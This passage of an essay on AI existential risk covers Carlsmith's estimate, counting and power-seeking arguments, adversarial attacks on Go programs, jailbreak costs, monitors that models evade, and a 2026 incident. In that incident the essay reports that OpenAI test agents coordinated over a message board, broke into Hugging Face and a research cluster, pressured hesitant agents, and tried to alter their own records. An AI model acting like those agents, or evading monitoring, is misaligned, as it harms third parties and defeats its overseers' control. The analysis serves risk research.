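| Feasibility: people can build such agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that are not agents may do the work |
| Difficulty: safe agents are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Training may remove most visible power-seeking, and tests may reveal the rest |
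| Damage: some of these agents seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the agents |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The agents might create a good future |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases in which AI systems seize power even though one of the premises is false. He left out other dangers, such as people using AI to take power. He also did not assume that one agent or company would dominate. Many separate failures could together disempower humanity, so someone who doubts that any developer will gain a decisive lead can still accept his argument.

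Since the estimate is a product, doubling any factor doubles the total. The factors closest to 100% have the least room to raise it.

| Change to one factor | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility rises from 65% to 95% | 7.5% |
| Difficulty rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Difficulty falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Catastrophe rises from 95% to 100% | 5.4% |

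In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI cannot easily account for the whole increase, because his other figures would give only 9.9% even if feasibility and incentives were both certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about difficulty, damage or disempowerment, unless he was counting more cases outside the six premises.

### What multiplication hides

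Carlsmith discussed several ways in which multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. People may judge the later premises without really imagining that the earlier ones are true. They may also hesitate to call anything 95% likely, in which case each extra premise lowers the total. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone gives six premises 60% each, the product is 4.7%. But if a single hidden fact would make all six true or all six false, the correct answer is 60%, because once the first premise is true the other five are certain.

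The estimate also depends on which conditions are multiplied. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks how catastrophe could come about rather than how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks this framing biases readers towards low estimates. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is similarly concerned that the risk may be disjunctive, meaning that several different routes lead to disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety requires the leading developer to align its systems, other developers to do the same, and governments to keep reckless groups from building their own. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is only about 51%. The same person might have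 given a much lower figure for disaster after working through six conditions for it.

The bias can also go the other way, because a short argument may leave out conditions that a longer one would make people consider. Carlsmith also suspected that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he had mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. As a check, he cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He already knew the original answer, so this is weak confirmation.

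His uncertainty about the individual premises made a larger difference. His low and high figures for them gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling how large the risk is.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky was just as confident in 2023, when he called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen" (quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*). MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the case more briefly, arguing that AI ability will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely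 be the wrong ones, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sugar provided energy. Modern people enjoy sweeteners that provide almost no energy, and they use contraception. Even people who understand evolution do this, because they care about things that once went along with reproductive success. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained AI systems to want things that went along with good scores in training, and to pursue them in strange forms once they have better options. They argue that this pursuit would kill people as a side effect.

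Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith partly because they ask a different question. His 5% estimate includes a large chance that nobody builds the systems by 2070, whereas they ask what would happen if somebody did. His estimate is 9.9% if one assumes that the systems are feasible and that people have incentives to build them. The systems he considers could also fall well short of superintelligence, so he might give a higher figure for the machines Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

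Most of the remaining gap comes from the premises about difficulty, damage and disempowerment. Carlsmith assigns these 40%, 65% and 40%, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put all three close to 100%. For the total to reach 95%, six equally likely premises would each have to be more than 99% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares are this confident partly because they think several of the premises share one cause. In their view, if developers cannot choose an AI's goals, the system will probably have different ones, have reasons to take power, and be clever enough to succeed.

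Yudkowsky and Soares also expect no second chance, arguing that methods which work on weak systems could fail on the first one strong enough to overpower humanity. Carlsmith thinks people would probably see many smaller failures first and might learn from them. This part of the disagreement depends heavily on speed. Carlsmith's expectation is more reasonable if capability rises gradually and no system gets far ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger if an intelligence explosion produces a decisive lead within weeks.

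*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an extended metaphor and offer no theory that data could refute. Nobody can directly test what a superintelligence would do, but critics quoted in *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* say the prediction should at least follow from a theory with evidence behind it. Evolution is one case in which selection produced unintended goals. Training differs in important ways, because developers can inspect a model's behaviour and correct it, and they start with an enormous record of what the model is supposed to value. The analogy makes wrong goals plausible, but it doesn't justify a probability near 100%.

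### Counting possible goals

Many writers use a counting argument to support the claim that AI will probably have the wrong goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains that these writers picture a vast number of possible goals, of which only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival. They conclude that, without a good reason to expect training to produce one of those goals, it will probably produce a different one.

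In a 2023 report, Carlsmith applied similar reasoning to schemers, systems that pretend to share their developers' goals during training so they can pursue their own later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be aligned would serve nearly all of them. Other systems need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, so there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that would do well in training.

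Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. In one example, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that give the right answers to those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others, so a network picked at random from all that fit the training data would almost certainly fail on new problems. But the trained network solved many of them.

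In another experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training instead found a network that was right 98.5% of the time. Training is evidently much more likely to find some of the networks that fit its data than others, so counting them is a poor way to predict which one it will find.

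Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the options are "the AI schemes" and "the AI does not scheme", each gets 50%. If one instead lists a million goals that a schemer could have and ten that an honest system could have, scheming becomes almost certain, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

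Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a separate goal that explains its behaviour. They think talk of goals mostly describes patterns of behaviour produced by training. In their example, a hospital's planning system generates possible operations and picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it considered many more plans, it would probably find absurd ones, such as cleaning the operating room for ever instead of operating. But they see little reason to expect it to blackmail the administration, even though that might prevent lawsuits. A system can therefore optimise a simple score very hard without developing a coherent goal of controlling the world.

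Carlsmith says he finds a looser version of the counting argument more convincing. It holds that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that the same argument could have been made about memorisation. Defenders reply that engineers had to discover how to prevent memorisation, and nobody yet knows that they have found a comparable method for preventing scheming.

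Developers can measure memorisation by giving a network new problems, but a schemer would do well on those too, as long as it thought people were still in control. Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals cannot produce a probability. But successful generalisation in arithmetic is only indirect evidence about what an agent would do with power it has never had.

### How much power an agent would want

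An agent with the wrong goals would not necessarily try to take over the world. The philosopher Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people devote their lives to getting it, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to amass resources first, since doing so would delay the delivery.

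Gallow then tests instrumental convergence under an assumption that should favour it. He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If two options have different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. When there are three or more options, he finds weak biases towards those that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

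Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random, and nobody would train one that way. In practice, training could make an agent more likely to want to do its assigned task. It could also favour ambitious, long-term goals, because customers want agents that can finish long projects, and such goals give an agent more reason to acquire resources than fetching milk does. Gallow's result shows that Bostrom's conclusion does not follow merely from an agent being intelligent and our not knowing its goals. Anyone who fears that AI will seek power therefore has to address the goals that training tends to produce.

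Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent would protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, argues that an agent which gives up a goal is not thereby irrational, because it no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This seems to conflict with Gallow's bias towards preserving desires. The argument may be right about irrationality, but it is less reassuring about behaviour, because a system that ranks plans by how well they serve its present goals would usually rank a plan that keeps those goals above one that abandons them. Sharadin raises a different problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Calling something a means to almost any goal requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and he argues that neither of two leading accounts supports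 a dangerous form of convergence.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

Only the claim about permanent disempowerment implies an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the usual evidence supports a much weaker claim. He would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else enough to outweigh that concern.

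Mathematical work has not settled whether a superintelligent agent would avoid shutdown. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about agents that move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They defined power roughly as the ability to do well under many possible rewards, and showed that states with more options give an agent more power for most ways of assigning the rewards. A simplified example shows why this seems to favour avoiding shutdown. If an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and values them all differently, there are 24 ways to assign the four values. Shutdown is best in 6 of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other 18, or 75%.

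Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and the agent has three alternatives, the best state is in Dreamland for 80% of the possible orderings. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose Dreamland. If this is correct, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it seems absurd because a sensible agent would see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, then counting states was never a good way to predict the agent's behaviour.

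The theorems also leave out how an agent gets its values. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. One could swap the two values on paper, but it was not luck that kept him from becoming a robber, and listing more crimes he could commit would not make it more likely that he became a criminal. Likewise, most rearrangements of an AI's values might favour resisting shutdown even if training is unlikely to produce any of them.

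These objections show that the theorems do not establish a high risk, but the objections do not establish a low risk either. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank depends on his concern for other people, and the dispute is largely about whether an AI would share that concern. An agent with a decisive advantage would also have less to fear from retaliation than a bank robber, so its behaviour would depend more on its scruples.

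### Whether language models learn human values

Thorstad thinks language models give some reason for optimism about those scruples. The brick-stacker and the key collector were simple systems that learned from narrow rewards, whereas a language model learns from text covering almost all areas of human knowledge, including a great deal of moral discussion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whom Thorstad cites, argue that such models understand people's intentions well enough to be less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction.

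He tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. He asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. Its reply was that it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. If future agents interpret goals this way, developers will not need to list every forbidden method, and differences between what people say and what they mean will be much less dangerous.

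A model's answer to a moral question is better evidence of what it knows than of what it would do. A system can describe a moral rule accurately without giving it much weight, and agents built on language models have sometimes broken rules they could explain. Developers also train these agents on tasks such as programming, where the reward may depend more on results than on good conduct. A system that was hiding its real goals would give the same reassuring answer as an honest one, so such questions are nearly useless for telling the two apart.

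But that reply can excuse the pessimist from ever changing their mind, because if good answers and good conduct both count as possible deception, no observation of a model's behaviour could reduce the estimated risk. Carlsmith avoids this by treating deception as a specific pattern in which the system must care about what happens after training, expect to gain from release, and escape detection. Each time developers look for such deception and don't find it, it becomes less likely, though less so if their methods are poor. Someone who lowered the difficulty premise from 40% to 10% because of this evidence would reduce Carlsmith's total to 1.3%. Someone who thinks the evidence shows only that models know the right answers would leave it near 5%.

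## Why rare failures matter more when there are few systems

An AI system with mostly good goals could still do great damage through rare failures. People tolerate rare failures in most technology because the failures happen separately. A lorry driver who falls asleep can cause a terrible crash, but the other drivers stay on the road. If copies of a single AI system drove all the lorries, one flaw could crash many of them on the same day.

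### Three kinds of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for at least three properties: reliability in unfamiliar conditions, resistance to attack, and stability of goals as a system becomes more capable. A spam filter might handle new kinds of ordinary mail reliably but still let spammers through if they change a few words. An AI agent would lack stable goals if it followed instructions while it was weak and stopped once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

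A system can remain skilled in new conditions but fail to achieve its intended goal. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and must dodge obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents could still dodge competently but tended to run to the end of the level and miss the coin. Like the key-collecting agent described earlier, they had learned a goal that fitted only their training levels.

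More varied training largely solved the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to fetch them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go back for coins an ordinary agent missed. This agent needed to practise in the new levels but received no rewards there.

Greater ability can make a wrong aim more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions and then rates those results. Better predictions make the agent more competent, including at pursuing the wrong aim if its ratings are biased.

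### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system has a chance p of failing each time it acts, and its failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the chance of failure per decision would have to be about one in a hundred million.

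Tests cannot easily establish that a failure rate is this low. A system that fails three times in a million actions on average has about a 5% chance of getting through a million test actions without a failure. A clean record of that length therefore does not rule out such a rate, which would mean about a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next million actions. Even this limited assurance depends on the tests resembling real use.

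Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding safeguards. If ten independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first. Even if a shared flaw disables all ten only 1% of the time, they fail together about a hundred million times as often as independent safeguards would.

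The same reasoning applies to copies of a model. Suppose a million copies each take one action, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure apiece. The average number of failures is one, however the copies are related, but the pattern differs:

| Arrangement | Chance of any failure | Failures when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| A million unrelated systems | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten unrelated models with 100,000 identical copies each | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
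| One model with a million identical copies | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |

Identical copies fail less often than unrelated systems, but they fail together. That is worse if society can recover from one failure at a time but not from a million at once. Copies see different inputs, so they would not all fail at exactly the same time, but a military crisis or a newly published attack could expose the same flaw in all of them within hours. Copies can also act together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A single agent with a decisive lead is the extreme case, because nobody else could make up for its failure.

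### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The arithmetic above applies to failures that happen by chance, but an attacker looks for the rare situation in which a system fails and then creates it. The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often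 changed only one move before the capture.

Giving KataGo more computing time per move protected it only partly. The attacker won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

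KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. After further training it won 47% of its games, even with KataGo searching much harder. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

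| Defence | Results of the new attackers |
|---|---|
| More training on positions from known attacks | One won 91% of games with a trick that did not involve rings. Another won 56% against a later version that searched deeply. |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | One won 81% with under 5% of the defender's computing power, but only 4% when the defender searched more. Another, with 26%, won 42% even against deep search. |
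| A different type of neural network | One won 78%. |

The defences made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but a defence against one version of the ring trick did not work against the next. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a mixed network design significantly reduced an existing attacker's success rate from 70.44%, but a newly trained attacker would be a harder test. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the same cycle elsewhere in machine learning, where defences are built against particular attacks and seldom resist different ones.

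These experiments concern one game, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should have been a favourable case for the programs. They were far better than any human, an attacker could only make legal moves, and human beginners can easily learn to avoid the ring trick. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaw in the about three years that people had used KataGo. Excellent average performance is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in the worst case.

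### How well safeguards hold on current models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Finding them was getting harder, though. Experts needed ten minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

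In data from a public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. If so, models will not become secure just by becoming more capable, but developers can improve their security considerably by working on safeguards.

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,000. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that this does not certify either model as secure. Schneier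 on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that people got around Fable 5's restrictions within days of its release, and Forkast reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results also depend on how testers measure them. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 models' responses to single messages with their responses to persistent attackers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a difference of at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models. Most looked safer in the single-message test, but some looked less safe. A buyer who saw only one set of scores could easily pick the wrong model.

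OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within instructions during ordinary work. In OpenAI's own results from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The company also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, partly because it is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misconduct that went unnoticed.

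### Whether anyone can rehearse the critical test

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he worries that they must succeed on the "first critical try". Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties this idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Conditions change when AI systems gain that ability, and developers cannot safely rehearse the change.

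They could simulate it, but the system might recognise the simulation. When the UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its tests, it found no model reasoning openly about deliberately underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. More recently, OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator.

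If progress is gradual, developers will have many earlier tries, and Carlsmith thinks people might learn from smaller failures. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if developers cannot solve alignment, they can learn to catch and fix misaligned models.

Fable 5 shows how such a correction can work. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses* reports that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch. The American government then imposed export controls, which led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic later brought it back with a new filter that the company says blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The correction depended on someone noticing the flaw, the harm being limited, and people still being able to switch the model off. If an agent hid its aims until it could win, no one would notice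 the flaw beforehand, and people could no longer switch the agent off by the time it acted.

Gradual deployment also needs enough time between systems. If capability doubles every year and developers take two months to find and repair a fault, capability grows by about 12% over those two months. If capability doubles every month, it quadruples in that time, and the lesson may no longer apply. The good behavior of today's models does not show that alignment is solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as fairly well aligned but the problem as still unsolved.

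### Systems that check one another

Using several different systems could in principle provide the redundancy that copies of one system lack. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of a thousand, and a second system blocks every attempt it detects but misses 10% of them. An attempt then gets through in only one task in ten thousand. But if the second system shares most of the agent's blind spots and misses 90%, attempts get through in nine tasks in ten thousand, compared with ten if there were no second system.

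Without any adaptation, the program that beat KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But all three programs shared the underlying weakness, and people used the ring trick to beat the other two as well. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the shared training method, in which a program learns by playing against itself, because changing the type of network did not remove the flaw.

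Language models from different companies also learn from similar text by similar methods. Adevărul's *Modelele AI au încercat să păcălească sistemele de securitate*, citing The Sun, reports that the UK institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic a search task and told them not to cheat, but all five tried to. Some looked for the answers online, while others tried to get them from the testing system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses many models that come from different publishers but build on the same few originals, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

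The benefit of diversity also depends on whether an attacker must get past every system or just one. If four independent models each have a 10% chance of failing under attack, an attacker who must get past all four has a 0.01% chance of success, while an attacker who needs to get past only one has a 34% chance. Public chatbots are closer to the second case, since someone refused by one model can try another. More developers would provide more independent models to use as checks, but would also give attackers more models to try.

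Checkers that work differently may add more redundancy than another model of the same kind. The UK AI Security Institute tested monitors that read a model's output against probes that look for signs of deliberate underperformance in its internal activity. On small models, the probes stayed accurate as tasks became harder, while the monitors got worse. Both lost accuracy when a larger model did a more complex task. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

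A checker must also be able to stop the agent it checks. Developers can give it that power while the agent runs on their computers and needs their permission to act. Even a fully independent checker could only warn people about an agent that already had a decisive lead.

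## Why the danger is divided into accident and misuse, and the accidents so far

If nobody can stop an agent, humanity's future depends on what that agent does. People who take the superintelligence perspective usually call a disaster misuse if the agent did what its controllers wanted, and an accident if it did not. So if an agent deliberately killed people when its controllers wanted something else, that would count as an accident. *AI Accidents*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Arnold and Toner, 2021), uses "accident" for malfunctions of machine learning systems, which is closer to the word's everyday meaning.

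### What the division covers

The division into accident and misuse seems to cover every case, because an agent either does what its controllers want or it doesn't. But "misuse" is an odd name for some cases. If well-meaning leaders tell a superintelligent agent to establish a permanent constitution, it might turn out to be terrible for people nobody had considered. With only two categories, this has to count as misuse because the agent obeyed, even though the leaders made an honest mistake about what is good.

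The division between accident and misuse works much less well without a single decisive agent. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) began a debate in which the researcher Steven Byrnes gave an example. Two countries are at war, and the generals on each side use a highly capable AI system to help them win. Both systems do what the generals want, and between them they kill everyone. Byrnes called this neither an accident nor misuse. The result of one decisive agent's actions depends largely on what its controllers want and whether it obeys them, but two agents can each carry out their orders and still help to cause a result that nobody ordered.

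Competition can also make both accidents and misuse more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer without rivals has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident and a 2% chance of causing one through misuse. If a race doubled both figures, because the developer tested its model less and spent less on keeping thieves and malicious customers away from it, the total would rise from 6% to 12%. Half of the risk would then come from the race, even though every possible catastrophe would still be classified as an accident or misuse.

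### Whether "accident" hides negligence

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, thinks the terms "accident" and "misuse" misrepresent who is responsible. "Accident" suggests to him that nobody could have foreseen the harm, whereas he expects developers to be reckless about risks they should have recognised. "Misuse" suggests a villain. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk for a large personal benefit. He compares the result to climate change.

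Krueger illustrated his argument with a slide on legal notions of culpability. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, distinguishes four levels that apply easily to a developer:

| State of mind | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Releases a model because it wants people to die |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain that people will die, and releases the model for some other reason |
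| Recklessness | Knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway |
| Negligence | Misses a risk that a careful developer would have noticed |

If "accident" means any result the developers did not want, only the first row is misuse, and "accident" covers the other three rows as well as pure bad luck. Krueger objected that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

Several people replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety discussed earlier, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more as if nobody was at fault. Byrnes mentioned the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for which an official commission assigned plenty of blame. But another commenter said that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests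 that nobody is to blame.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to replacing "accident" with "recklessness" because researchers might find that they did not feel reckless and conclude that their work was safe. Byrnes wanted some way to keep the distinction between accident and misuse because newcomers often assume that anyone who warns about AI is worried about bad people using it, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

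Krueger said Shah's point was good, but still worried that people would think developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution. He later clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed.

The disagreement matters most when people choose a remedy. Technical research should help if developers cause harm because they do not understand their systems. It may change little if they understand the risk and take it because they expect to profit, in which case liability or outside inspection would probably do more. Someone who classifies both cases as accidents could easily fund only research.

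### Some hard cases

Suppose a company believes that three more months of testing would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. It releases its model anyway, because a rival is about to release one. If a catastrophe follows, it is an accident by the usual definition, because nobody wanted it. But the company knowingly accepted twice the risk. Waiting might also have achieved little if the rival's model was just as dangerous. The example combines accident, recklessness and structural risk, so any single label would leave out part of the explanation.

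When someone secretly trains a model to serve one person, it is unclear who counts as its controller, because the model disobeys the company that owns it and obeys the person who tampered with it. The company's directors might call the result an accident, but misuse is the better description because the harm comes from someone's plan.

Bensinger considers a would-be dictator who builds a superintelligence to seize power but fails to align it. The system pursues some other goal and kills everyone, including the dictator. He counts this as an accident because the dictator's wishes made no difference to the outcome. That classification is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the system does. For someone trying to prevent the disaster, the dictator's motive still matters because it explains why the dictator built the system.

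An agent that breaks rules to score well in a test is also hard to classify, because it disobeys its instructions but may be doing what its training rewarded. Such rule-breaking happened on a large scale in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym tests how well AI agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI began running it on tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. To measure what the models could do, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use.

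Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

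On 11 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, and hundreds of others abandoned their work to join in. About 700 took part, roughly 95% of them copies of an unreleased research model and the rest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the remainder the next day.

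According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alert on 19 July finally led staff to investigate. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

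### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check whether they had found the answers in the permitted way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

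The agents knew they were breaking the rules. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read show agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joining anyway because it might help the group. In late July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents might not have thought of their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may still have been right that damage was not the aim. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it did not want to cause unauthorised harm. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

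Some agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn how to cheat. Agents recruited volunteers with little of their computing budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. At least 20% of the agents studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated grader and did not mention fooling people.

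OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. A habit of getting high scores by any available means, with nothing to make the agents give up, was enough to produce this behaviour without a desire for power.

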